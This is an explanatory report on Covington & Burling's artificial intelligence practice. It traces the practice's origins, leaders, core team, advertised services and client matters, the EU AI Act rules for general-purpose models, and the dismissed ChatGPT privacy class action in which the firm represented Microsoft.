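# Covington &amp; Burling's artificial intelligence practice: formation, lawyers, clients and rankings

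## The firm and the first public traces of its AI practice

Covington & Burling LLP is an international law firm based in Washington, DC. J. Harry Covington and Edward Burling founded it in 1919. It has 330 partners and more than 1,300 lawyers, according to Chambers and Partners' *Covington & Burling LLP*, a directory profile that uses the firm's own figures. In its description in Open Legal Blog Archive's *Covington & Burling LLP*, the firm lists five offices in the United States (Washington, New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Palo Alto), three in Europe (London, Brussels and Frankfurt), three in East Asia (Beijing, Shanghai and Seoul) and one each in Dubai and Johannesburg. Its Chambers profile also lists one in Boston. Covington markets itself above all on its regulatory expertise and its knowledge of how government works. For eight or nine years it has also run a team, first called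 the AI Initiative and now the AI Group, that advises companies on the law and policy of artificial intelligence.

Large law firms sort their lawyers into practice groups by the kind of legal work they do, such as antitrust or data privacy. In a cross-practice initiative, lawyers stay in their own practice groups but work together on a subject that raises problems no single group can handle.

For example, Murawski (2019) reported in *Wanted*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, that Lindsey Tonsager, a Covington partner in San Francisco, had described company sales that fell apart over training data. The company for sale had claimed a legal right to the data behind its algorithms, and the buyer's checks showed that it had none. Catching this takes a corporate lawyer to run the deal, someone else who can read the data contracts, and often a privacy lawyer. Tonsager estimated that she spent 40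 to 50 percent of her working time on AI. Robert Kantner, who co-led the AI team at Jones Day, another large firm, estimated 25 to 30 percent. Even prominent members of these teams therefore spent at least half their time on other work, so a firm's head count can overstate how much of its lawyers' time goes to AI.

### Dating the start

Covington's lawyers were writing about AI policy before the firm had a visible team for it. On 4 May 2016, the firm's privacy blog, Inside Privacy, published *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (Bender, 2016), which described the US government's plans for four public workshops and a new interagency committee. That October, the blog published a summary of the White House report that followed the workshops. The summary survives as The National Law Review's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.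 Neither post mentions an AI team.

The only known date for the practice's founding comes from a July 2019 newspaper article. Murawski wrote that Covington had created an initiative in 2017 "to coordinate AI services", and that by then it included more than 40 of the firm's roughly 1,000 lawyers. The article gives no month and no source for the year, which presumably came from the firm. Covington seems not to have announced the launch, since no press release or blog post about it has surfaced, though one may have existed and since disappeared from the firm's website.

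The firm's own dated documents start later. In January 2018 it listed among its publications *What Is a Robot Under EU Law* (2018), an article in *The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law*, which shows only an interest in the subject. The earliest known "Covington Artificial Intelligence Update" appears in the firm's blog archive for late March 2018 and covers China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The full text, published on Inside Privacy as *China's Vision for the Next Generation of AI*, ends with a promise of further posts on local rules and national standards, so someone at the firm was planning a series by March. A post on Chinese AI standards appears in the archive for July 2018.

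The update on the Pentagon's AI centre also dates from July. Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan had ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center on 27 June, and The National Law Review's *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update* (2018), published on 16 July, explained the order to companies that sell to the military. The centre was to run large joint projects, build a common base of data and tools, strengthen partnerships inside and outside government, and develop standards for AI. Any military AI project costing more than $15 million a year would have to be coordinated with it. This is ordinary work for a government-contracts practice, published under an AI label. The label was not yet used consistently, since the July archive lists the same piece twice, once as an "AI Update" and once under the longer title. It was also only the label of a newsletter, and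 the post does not mention an AI team at the firm.

The team's name appears in September 2018. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2018) lists a webinar on 12 September hosted by "Covington's global interdisciplinary AI Initiative". A post on the firm's technology blog, Inside Tech Media, introduced the partner Lee Tiedrich as co-chair of the initiative. The post was about a roundtable at the Embassy of Singapore on 25 September, where Tiedrich spoke alongside the ambassador and the dean of Duke University's business school. A team with co-chairs has some formal structure, so it was probably not new that month. The initiative certainly existed by September 2018, and 2017 is a plausible year for its creation, but the only evidence for 2017 is one sentence in one article.

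### Two claims about how early it was

In its 2026 brochure, *Artificial Intelligence*, Covington writes that its AI Group has been helping clients for "almost a decade". The phrase is fair if the count starts in 2017, which gives about nine years. It is a stretch if the count starts with the first dated appearance of the AI Initiative, which gives between seven and a little over eight years, depending on the month of the brochure. The firm could have claimed a full decade by counting from the 2016 blog posts but did not, so it probably also has 2017 in mind. This adds little support for the 2017 date, because Murawski very likely got that date from Covington.

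The bolder claim appears in *Lee Tiedrich*, a biography that the consultancy Analysis Group uses to present Tiedrich as an expert for hire. It describes the AI Initiative as "one of the first such efforts at an Am Law 50 firm". The Am Law 50 are the fifty US law firms with the highest gross revenue in the trade magazine *The American Lawyer*'s annual ranking. The claim therefore covers only those firms, and others among them may have started earlier.

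At least one firm was earlier. On 21 November 2016 K&L Gates (2016) announced a firmwide AI initiative for clients that were developing AI or building it into their products. K&L Gates had about 2,000 lawyers at the time and was almost certainly an Am Law 50 firm. Earlier that month it had announced a $10 million gift to Carnegie Mellon University for the study of ethics in computing. The announcement of the AI initiative named two partners as heads, David McDonald in Seattle and David Lehman in Pittsburgh, and listed the practices that would supply members, from intellectual property to insurance coverage. McDonald said the initiative crossed practices because the legal issues "do not fit neatly into one traditional bucket". Covington's initiative has no comparable launch announcement.

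Other large firms started AI practices later. Gibson Dunn (2018) launched a practice group for AI and automated systems on 17 December 2018. Paul Hastings and DLA Piper both started AI practices between March and July 2019, according to Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Fill Void Left by Lawmakers in AI Discrimination Space* (2019). Covington was about a year or more ahead of all three if the 2017 date is right, but only three months ahead of Gibson Dunn if its practice is dated from the September 2018 documents.

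The claim to be "one of the first" is plausible given these dates, but four rivals are a small sample of fifty firms. Others may have set up teams as quietly as Covington apparently did. Jones Day, for example, had an AI team by July 2019, but it is unclear when that team started.

### From AI Initiative to AI Group

Covington at first paired AI with the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning everyday devices that connect to the internet, such as smart speakers and cars. But the two had separate newsletters in March 2018. Inside Global Tech's *Covington Internet of Things Update* (2018) dates from 19 March and refers to another update from the week before, so the IoT series is slightly older than the first known AI one.

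By August 2018 Covington had begun to combine the labels, and its blog archive for that month has two posts headed "Covington AI/IoT Update". One concerned a proposed federal rule on vehicles. The other discussed whether an online shopper injured by a defective product can sue the developer of the algorithm that recommended it. The firm answered, in Inside Global Tech's *machine learning*, that there was little precedent and that the risk looked limited. Covington also continued to publish posts headed "AI Update", including one on a forum that the Federal Communications Commission held in November.

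The pairing of AI with the Internet of Things (IoT) became regular on 1 May 2019, when Covington issued *AI and IoT Legislative Developments* (2019), the first of a quarterly series on new bills. It covered the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal proposal to make certain companies study their automated decision systems for accuracy, bias and security, and a California bill to stop smart speakers from recording conversations. Covington invited questions to five members of its "Artificial Intelligence and Internet of Things" initiatives. The plural "initiatives" means that on paper these were two teams, with a shared newsletter and list of contacts. The firm's update for the third quarter of 2026, in Inside Global Tech's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, still covers AI, connected vehicles and the IoT together.

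The AI Toolkit, Covington's web page of AI guidance and news for clients, has changed more. The older version, Covington's *Artificial Intelligence*, carries items from 2019 to May 2023. It has sections for regions, legal issues and industries, and links to related work on blockchain and the metaverse. Much of its advice is about making AI "trustworthy", which the firm explained as secure, reliable, explainable and fair, with proper accountability and privacy. It also includes notes on AI in hiring and on wearable devices at work, and a few items on generative AI from 2023.

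The 2026 version, Covington's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit*, has four main headings: global regulatory developments, governance, transactions and litigation. Governance means a company's internal policies and checks for using AI, and it includes much of what was previously under "trustworthy AI". Litigation used to be one entry in a long list of the firm's capabilities and now takes up a quarter of the page. The firm still has a single mailing list for AI and the IoT.

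The team also changed its name at some point in these years. It was still using the old name in April 2020, when Tiedrich, Altvater and Yoon (2020), in *Recent Developments in Artificial Intelligence Law and Policy*, drew attention to their article of the same title in *The Regulatory Review*, a University of Pennsylvania publication. The author's note to Tiedrich's article lists Tiedrich as co-chair of the firm's "global and multi-disciplinary Artificial Intelligence Initiative". The 2026 brochure uses the name "global, multi-disciplinary AI Group". No announcement of the change has surfaced, and the exact year is unknown.

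The near-identical wording suggests that both names refer to the same team, as does the overlap in people. Three contacts from the older toolkit, Micaela McMurrough, Moritz Hüsch and Jennifer Johnson, are among the five leaders of the AI Group listed in the brochure. The same brochure also uses the names "AI team" and "AI practice". Covington now claims more than 300 members for the team, which gave it a reason to drop "Initiative", a word that sounds provisional.

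### Advising on AI and using it

Covington also has a director of artificial intelligence, who is not one of the AI Group's leaders. In July 2024 the firm announced that Todd Itami had rejoined as Director of Artificial Intelligence and E-Discovery Solutions and as of counsel, a senior rank outside the partnership. Itami's task was to bring AI and other software into the firm's e-discovery work for clients, which involves finding, sorting and handing over electronic documents in a lawsuit or investigation. The outside report, Bloomberg Law's *Covington Names Todd Itami Director of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is a few automated paragraphs based on the firm's statement and confirms little beyond the timing.

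Itami's side of the firm uses AI to do legal work, such as searching a client's emails, while lawyers in the AI Group advise clients about AI, for example on what a bank's contract with an AI supplier should contain. Itami's side is the E-Discovery, AI, and Information Governance Practice, which Ed Rippey and Leeanne Mancari co-chaired at the time of the appointment. Tara Emory, a special counsel in Washington, works in the same field. The legal software company Relativity put Emory on a list of 24 "AI Visionaries" in 2025, according to Covington's *Tara Emory Named AI Visionary by Relativity* (2025). None of these four lawyers is among the 32 core members of the AI team in the firm's 2026 brochure, and e-discovery is not among the 19 disciplines listed there.

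The separation is not complete. Itami also advises companies on their own use of AI, and Covington's general web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists e-discovery among the areas where the firm handles AI questions. The AI Initiative's September 2018 webinar was about lawyers using AI. Pierce (2018), previewing it in *AI Update*, wrote that lawyers have a duty under the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and that this duty may come to include AI. The webinar was also to cover the consequences when an AI tool goes wrong, from malpractice claims to state bar sanctions.

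## The lawyers who have led the practice

Lee Tiedrich, the first known leader of the AI Initiative, earned a degree in electrical engineering from Duke University in 1988 and a law degree from the University of Pennsylvania in 1991, according to Covington's *2021 Technology Forum Bios* (2021), a set of speakers' biographies for a client conference that January. She spent 28 years at Covington, more than 20 of them as a partner, and worked mainly on intellectual property and technology deals. A profile by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, from her time at the firm, lists patent licences, cloud contracts, software development agreements and "data collaborations" among the agreements she negotiated. A lawyer doing such deals would have encountered AI early, because contracts have to specify who owns a trained model and who may use the data behind it.

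Tiedrich was a co-chair by September 2018, but it is unclear who the other chair was then. By January 2021, the other co-chair was Lindsey Tonsager, a San Francisco partner. Covington's 2021 biographies give both of them the title, and Stanford Law School's conference page, *Lindsey Tonsager*, also describes Tonsager as co-chair. Some later biographies of Tiedrich omit that she shared the role. Duke AI Health and the University of Maryland's *Lee J. Tiedrich* both say she "led" the initiative, while Analysis Group says, more accurately, that she "co-led" it.

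Lee Tiedrich left Covington in the second half of 2021. Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence 2021* (2021), a guide in which lawyers from several countries answer questions about AI law, still lists her as co-chair, and her chapter mentions a patent dataset released that July. Duke's interview about her move, *From Covington & Burling to Duke University*, is dated Monday 6 December without a year, but 6 December fell on a Monday in 2021, and Duke University's *Lee J Tiedrich* lists her appointments there from 2022.

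Since leaving, Tiedrich has taught at Duke and the University of Maryland, started a consultancy and advised several public bodies on AI. She was senior AI adviser to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). She was also a senior adviser to the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by more than 30 countries and multilateral organisations.

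Her work for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, is closer to her old practice. She co-wrote their 2025 policy paper on intellectual property in AI systems trained on scraped data, which software copies in bulk from websites. More than 40 countries approved it, according to the University of Maryland; Analysis Group says 44. She also co-chaired the Global Partnership's work on intellectual property and on AI and the environment. She took part in the EU AI Office's working group on the Code of Practice, which concerns the duties of companies that make general-purpose AI models. Analysis Group writes only that she "participated", so her influence on the text is unknown.

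These roles are Tiedrich's own, not Covington's. Neither of the firm's 2021 biographies of her mentions any of them, and Covington does not claim them in its 2026 brochure.

### The handover

New leaders were in place within weeks of the Duke interview. Covington's *Navigating Digital Ecosystems*, the programme for a client conference in January 2022, names Jennifer Johnson, Micaela McMurrough and Moritz Hüsch as co-chairs of "Technology, Artificial Intelligence & Internet of Things". All three came from the IoT team. A year earlier, Johnson and Hüsch had co-chaired only the IoT Initiative. McMurrough had held no chair's title, though Covington's *Data in a Connected World* (2021), the programme for that year's conference, listed the IoT among her fields.

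It is less clear when Tonsager stopped being co-chair. The 2022 programme describes her only as a privacy lawyer, but this is weak evidence that she had left the post, since the 2021 programme did the same while she was co-chair. She now chairs Covington's global Data Privacy and Cybersecurity practice (Covington, 2026). That bigger job may explain why she no longer leads the AI team, though she is still a core member.

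The biographies also show roughly when "Group" replaced "Initiative". Both of the firm's 2021 biographies of Tiedrich use the old name. Covington's *2023 Technology Forum Bios* (2023) lists Johnson as co-chair of the AI and IoT "Groups" but McMurrough as co-chair of the AI and IoT "initiative". McMurrough's biography still said "initiative" in August 2026. Covington probably never renamed the team formally, and the new name spread from one document to the next.

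### The five leaders in 2026

The 2026 brochure lists Lisa Peets and Yaron Dori as co-chairs alongside the three from 2022. All five built their careers in older fields of law.

Peets divides her time between London and Brussels and specialises in technology regulation. She advises companies on the rules and lobbies on new ones, work the firm calls "legislative advocacy". Her January 2021 biography covered copyright, data protection, online commerce, technical standards and trade controls, but did not mention AI, except perhaps under "emerging technologies". Three months later, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Her current biography page, Covington's *Lisa Peets*, includes AI among the EU and UK rules on which she advises. The blog posts listed there cover the AI Act from the political deal of December 2023, through the European Parliament's vote of 523 to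 46, to the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system and which uses the law bans.

Dori, in Washington, started in telecommunications. According to Covington's biography of him, he advised network companies on regulation, then on privacy once their networks could collect customers' data, and now on the AI they add to their services. The biography lists 37 past and current matters. Only the first two are explicitly about AI. In one he advises a "major technology company" on developing and using AI in its products, and in the other he advises a company described the same way on federal and state AI bills. Most of the rest involve telecommunications and consumer law, such as Altice's $17.7 billion purchase of the cable company Cablevision, or the rules on automated calls. The list goes back many years, so it doesn't show how much of his current work is about AI.

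Johnson, also in Washington, is a communications and media lawyer with three decades of experience. She often appears before the Federal Communications Commission and negotiates the contracts under which television channels reach viewers. Chambers notes that she used to co-chair the firm's communications and media practice. According to Covington's *Jennifer Johnson*, her AI work consists of product advice and technology deals, which she also handles for connected cars and other internet-connected devices. She is on the editorial board of *The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law*. Many of the recent posts under her name cover state AI laws. One explains the Illinois act of July 2026 on the largest AI models, which requires outside audits, unlike similar laws in New York and California.

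Hüsch is a contracts lawyer in Frankfurt who handles licensing, outsourcing and data deals, especially for drug and healthcare companies. Covington's *Moritz Hüsch* gives him the title of co-chair for AI but lists no AI work, only related subjects such as big data, digital health and the cloud. An interview with him that Covington published during the pandemic describes his practice in almost the same words, without the AI title. He was at least speaking about AI by then. At the January 2021 conference, he joined Tiedrich and a London colleague for a session on finding data to train algorithms.

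Before becoming a lawyer, McMurrough graduated from West Point and served as a US Army intelligence officer with a 1,200-member unit in Afghanistan. She earned her law degree in 2007 and has worked on commercial lawsuits and cybersecurity in Covington's New York office. Her cybersecurity work began soon after she joined, when the firm paired her with David Fagan, a co-chair of its cyber practice, to help a client through a serious attack. In Covington's *Contributions, Achievements and Observations of Outstanding Female Professionals* (2025), she describes the case as "an existential crisis" for the client.

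Covington's *Micaela McMurrough* includes AI in her title but mentions no AI work in its description of her practice. The blog posts on the same page give a better idea of her work. Several from 2026 are about AI and security, including federal guidance on adopting AI agents and a White House scheme for sharing information about software flaws that AI has found. Another covers a February ruling in which a judge refused to protect legal strategy material that a criminal defendant had generated with an AI tool. Her name on the posts shows which subjects she follows, but not who drafted them or whether any client paid for advice on those subjects.

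The biographies are also inconsistent about who leads the group. Those of Hüsch, Johnson and McMurrough include an AI title, but those of Peets and Dori do not, and only the brochure identifies the two as AI Group leaders. According to their biographies, both sit on the eight-member Management Committee, one of the firm's top committees. This is some evidence that AI matters to the firm, but not strong evidence, because Covington (2021) announced Peets's election to the committee in February 2021, when Tiedrich and Tonsager were still running the AI Initiative.

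None of these biographies gives the share of a lawyer's time spent on AI. The only such figure for anyone at Covington is the estimate of 40 to 50 percent that Tonsager gave a journalist in 2019. Tonsager was then a co-chair of the AI Initiative, and the IoT had its own leaders. The present leaders have broader roles, so the figure could well be lower for some of them. It could also be higher, because much AI law has appeared since 2019.

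### The core team

The brochure names 32 "core members" of the AI team, including all five leaders. The firm claims more than 300 members for the whole group.

| Office | Core members |
| --- | --- |
| Washington | 14 |
| San Francisco | 6 |
| Palo Alto | 5 |
| London | 3 |
| New York | 2 |
| Frankfurt | 1 |
| Dubai | 1 |

Of the 32 people on the team, which Covington calls "global", 27 work in the United States, including 14 in Washington. The list has nobody in Beijing, Shanghai, Seoul or Johannesburg, and nobody based in Brussels, where the EU makes its AI rules.

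The count by office slightly understates the team's international reach, since Peets spends part of her time in Brussels. Yan Luo, now in Palo Alto, was a partner in Beijing in January 2021 and advised multinational companies on Chinese data and cybersecurity rules. Two of the five leaders work in Europe. The word "global" fairly describes the laws the team covers and is reasonably fair for its leadership. The core team is American, with a small European branch and one lawyer in the Gulf. The other members may be more spread out, but the brochure does not name them.

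The lawyers on the list are also senior. Of the 32, 27 are partners and the other five hold counsel titles. The list includes no associates, so it doesn't identify the junior lawyers who usually do much of the research and drafting. James Yoon was an associate in the AI Initiative and in the privacy and commercial litigation groups when he wrote the 2021 Lexology chapter with Tiedrich and Terrell McSweeny.

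The core members' specialties vary as much as the leaders' do. Suzanne Bell in Palo Alto negotiates alliances between technology companies. Adrian Perry in New York works on music and sports deals, and by 2021 he was advising on deals for AI products. Winslow Taub in San Francisco was an engineer before he was a lawyer. Libbie Canter in Washington advises banks and drug companies on privacy.

### Experience in government

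Covington also advertises its lawyers' past government work in its brochure, which mentions a judge of the "U.S. Court of Claims", more than one assistant attorney general (a senior post at the Department of Justice), and a deputy general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, has applied existing law to AI in the absence of a general federal statute. For example, its January 2021 settlement with the photo app company Everalbum required the company to delete models built from users' pictures.

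Covington does not name the people it describes, and the core list only partly matches the descriptions. The judge is almost certainly Sarah Wilson, who sat on the US Court of Federal Claims before joining the firm and chaired its product safety practice in 2021. Wilson is not among the 32 core members, so "our team" must mean the wider group. She was also a deputy assistant attorney general, a rank below the one in the brochure. None of the biographies cited here lists a post as assistant attorney general or as deputy general counsel at the FTC, although other lawyers in the group may have held those posts.

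McSweeny, a core member in Washington, was an FTC commissioner, one of the few presidential appointees who run the agency. The brochure also omits this post, which is more senior than any FTC job it mentions. She also held senior positions in the White House, the Department of Justice and the Senate, according to Lexology. Her field is competition and consumer protection law.

At least three other core members have worked in government. Laura Kim held senior positions at the FTC and worked at the Department of Education. Holly Fechner was policy director for Senator Edward Kennedy, according to the ChIPs speaker profile *Holly Fechner*. Doug Sprague in San Francisco is a former federal prosecutor who now defends companies and individuals in investigations. This experience is all in American government and mostly in enforcement or law-making, which is useful to a company that faces an FTC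 inquiry or wants to influence a bill. It is less obviously useful for the contracts and internal policies that also make up much of the group's advertised work.

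## Services and clients in the firm's own account

The main public descriptions of the AI Group's work are Covington's 2026 brochure and its web page on AI. Both are marketing, so the firm had no reason to mention cases it lost. They are good evidence of what Covington wants to sell, but weaker evidence of how its lawyers spend their time. Much of the wording is the same in both, so neither confirms the other. The brochure is more useful because it adds a list of past matters and some figures.

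### What the lawyers produce

The brochure gives eight examples of the group's expertise, which fall into roughly five kinds of work.

For corporate AI governance, Covington drafts policies on staff use of AI and "vendor AI due diligence templates", which are standard questions for a company to ask AI suppliers before buying. It also advises on putting the policies into practice. The brochure includes no samples, but other firms offer similar documents. *McDermott's AI Toolkit*, from McDermott Will & Schulte, has a standard for acceptable use of generative AI, an intake form for new uses, a template for an inventory of AI tools and a charter for a governance committee. If a company has such documents and an employee wants a tool to summarise customer complaints, the employee fills in the form, the committee checks the request against the policy, and the company questions the supplier. When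 Robinson Cole, another law firm, reviews suppliers, it looks at how they train their models, how long they keep data and which subcontractors they use.

Compliance advice on a particular use is usually an opinion on the legal risk. The brochure gives intellectual property and commercial liability as general examples, and lists more specific past matters. AI platforms asked about privacy law when they acquired people's text, voice and biometric data for training. An online platform asked about competition law because it used AI to respond to consumer behaviour. A technology trade association asked how existing US anti-discrimination law applies to AI systems.

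In transactions, the lawyers write and negotiate contracts. At least 12 of the brochure's 33 matters involve a contract or a deal. In one, a clean energy consortium licensed AI software and solar technology for a 100-megawatt power plant in South Africa. In others, a consumer brand outsourced the automation of several internal functions, and a healthcare company agreed to develop digital tools with an NHS trust, a public hospital body in Britain. Covington also writes standard forms for clients to reuse.

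Public policy work includes tracking new laws and trying to shape them. Covington publishes some of its tracking free on its blogs. Inside Global Tech covered the federal AI bills of late 2023, including a draft act against unauthorised digital replicas of people and proposals on transparency for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. Inside Privacy covered a European Commission consultation on copyright duties for AI developers that closed on 9 January 2026. Paying clients presumably get advice on how such proposals affect them.

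Covington offers advice on "achieving legislative and regulatory goals", which would include lobbying. The clearest example is Yaron Dori's work on federal and state AI bills, described in his Covington biography. None of the 33 matters in the brochure is described as lobbying on a bill. The closest is an analysis for a cloud provider of the benefits of AI in manufacturing and the policy questions it may raise, which sounds like a paper meant for officials.

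The last kind of work Covington advertises is litigation and investigations, which includes lawsuits, government investigations in the US and the EU, and inquiries by Congress. The 33 matters in its brochure include only one lawsuit and no investigations. This doesn't show that Covington lacks investigation work, since companies rarely want their lawyers to advertise that they are under investigation.

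### Buying generative AI for an airline

One listed client is a "major airline" that Covington advised on "multiple commercial agreements to obtain generative AI services enterprise-wide". The firm gives no further details, and the terms are unknown. Other lawyers have published advice on such contracts, and a hypothetical airline can illustrate the issues involved.

Suppose the airline wants an AI assistant for its call centres, mechanics and personnel department. Staff will paste in passenger records, repair logs and pricing plans, so the contract must specify whether the supplier may train its models on that data. The law firm Tucker Ellis calls this "perhaps the single most important provision" and recommends expressly banning such training.

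A ban on training may not be enough, because the airline may have no right to share some of the material. Privacy laws and contracts with third parties can forbid it, according to Koley Jessen's *5 Contract Considerations for Customers of Generative AI Solutions*. Passenger records raise privacy problems, and a confidential manual from an aircraft manufacturer would raise contractual ones. The airline could also lose legal protection for its own trade secrets if it shares them without limiting how the supplier may use or disclose them.

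Suppliers also want to limit what customers do with the answers. Morgan Lewis' *Key Concepts in AI Contracting* (2025) discusses clauses that stop a customer from using a supplier's tool or its output to develop a competing product. The airline should check whether such a clause would prevent it from training its own booking assistant on the answers it has paid for, and whether the clause covers contractors and agents, whom the airline cannot fully control.

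If the assistant makes a mistake, such as telling a passenger the wrong refund rule, someone has to bear the cost. Morgan Lewis' *Headwinds in AI Negotiations* (2025) suggests measurable accuracy targets or a promise that a person will check the output. Paying for those checks is easy to justify for aircraft repairs, but it would defeat the purpose of a tool that answers questions about lost luggage. A company-wide contract therefore needs different rules for different uses.

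The product may also change after the airline signs. One article in National Law Review recommends including a way to update the contract after major changes to the model. It also recommends an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover the airline's losses if a third party claims that the model or its training data infringed intellectual property. JD Supra's *Byte-Sized Terms* also covers whether the customer can take its data when it changes supplier.

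The airline's older contracts also need attention, since its software suppliers may add AI to products it already uses. *Contracting around AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes "AI addenda" that companies attach to ordinary service agreements, sometimes long after signing the agreements. If the airline has European passengers, an EU rule requires its chatbot to tell them they are dealing with AI. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The contract should specify which company makes sure the notice appears.

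### Is it a general-purpose AI model?

Covington also advised a company on whether its services count as a "general purpose AI model" under the EU AI Act. The client develops AI models and runs an AI platform for connected products. In its brochure, Covington already calls the client a "general purpose AI model developer", which either reveals the answer or is loose wording.

A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of different tasks, and that other companies can build into their own products. Generality is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, therefore added a rule of thumb. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, a model normally qualifies if it meets two conditions:

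- Its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- It can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

The Commission associates that amount of computing with models of about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the guidelines' example of a model that exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is versatile enough. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

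A model for connected products looks as narrow as the transcription model if it only turns spoken commands into settings for a washing machine, but it looks general if it also answers general questions and drafts messages.

The lawyers would then have to identify the model's provider. Under the guidelines, that is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, including by selling access online or building the model into an app. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the changes use more than a third of the computing used to make the original, and even then it has to document only its changes. So a platform business that lightly adapts a model it bought would probably avoid these duties, while one that trains its own may have to meet them.

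If the answer is yes, the provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the first threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

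If the answer is no, none of these duties apply, although the Act's other rules may still cover the product. The strictest of those rules concern "high-risk" uses such as hiring. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models, according to an article in National Law Review.

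| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to investigate and fine those providers; transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
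| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Covington's client makes both models and a platform, so an answer of yes could put the platform under the AI Office too. The brochure doesn't date the advice, and the client may have asked before any of this was settled.

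### The 33 matters

Covington says it works for both developers and deployers of AI, and its list of matters supports this. Many entries are only a line long, so sorting them into these two groups takes some judgement.

| Type of entry | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 10 | Makers of general-purpose models; a company behind AI-generated music |
| Deployers | 10 | The airline; a credit card issuer; a sports league |
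| Service with no client | 5 | Tracking policy on generative AI |
| Unclear or neither | 8 | A trade association; a financial data aggregator |

A few entries could be classified differently. The healthcare company working with the NHS trust, listed as unclear, may be a developer, and the "Fortune 500 companies" could be developers or deployers. Small changes would still leave the two groups roughly balanced.

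The list also describes less distinct client work than its length suggests. Four of the five entries without a client repeat the brochure's own description of its services almost word for word, mostly with "generative" added. Two other entries are nearly identical. One concerns a large technology company whose subsidiaries use generative AI, and the other concerns "a company" whose subsidiaries do the same. In both, Covington advised on terms of use, internal policies and contracts with AI suppliers. The entries may describe two clients or one matter written up twice. Another six entries refer to groups of clients, such as "AI platforms", so nobody outside the firm can tell how many companies they cover.

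Some entries have little to do with AI. The work for the data aggregator concerned deleting and anonymising financial information that software had collected from other companies' systems, and the entry doesn't mention AI. A drug discovery company that uses AI needed help reorganising its clinical programmes.

Covington leaves most clients unnamed. One exception is ServiceNow, which it calls "a digital workflow company" but names in the same sentence as the buyer of two AI start-ups, Passage AI and Loom Systems. ServiceNow confirmed both deals when it announced the Passage AI purchase, which it expected to complete by the end of March 2020, so the "representative" matters go back about six years. Loom's software helps companies prevent and fix IT faults, and Passage AI's automates replies to customers in several languages, according to ERP Today's *ServiceNow acquires Loom Systems and Passage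 AI*. Another client, described as a "professional sports league" that launched an "NHL Chatbot", is presumably the National Hockey League.

### The ChatGPT lawsuit

The first matter on the list is the dismissal of a class action over the training of ChatGPT, for "a major technology company", which was Microsoft. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed in a federal court in California on 5 September 2023, lists Microsoft as a defendant, with claims including invasion of privacy and receipt of stolen property. Covington (2025) named Microsoft as its client when the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper, chose the case as one of its top verdicts of 2024. Kate Cahoy, a core member of the AI team who worked on the case, also named Microsoft as the client in Bloomberg Law's *They've Got Next* (2025). OpenAI, the other main defendant, seems to have had its own lawyers, since Cooley's *Litigator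 of the Week* (2024) reports a win for OpenAI in a class action with matching claims.

The plaintiffs argued that OpenAI had trained its models on personal information taken from the internet, and that Microsoft had built those models into its products. Microsoft replied that the plaintiffs had not shown they were harmed. In its motion, it also complained of 198 pages of "doomsday hyperbole about AI as a threat to civilization", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft says AI data privacy lawsuit 'devotes 198 pages to doomsday hyperbole'*.

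The judge dismissed the complaint on 24 May 2024, largely because of how it was written. Its policy concerns suited a town hall better than a courtroom, according to Law360's *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder* (2024). Law360's case summary, *T. et al v. OpenAI LP et al*, adds that distracting allegations made it "nearly impossible" to judge whether the claims were adequate. The plaintiffs could have tried again but chose not to.

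Covington won the case for its client, but the ruling did not settle whether training on scraped personal data breaks privacy law. Cahoy told Bloomberg Law that the case "set legal precedent" that helped get a similar case against Google dismissed. Covington's announcement says only that another judge cited the decision. A trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, and this one was about an overlong complaint, so it is a weak precedent for AI law.

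### Work on the safety of advanced models

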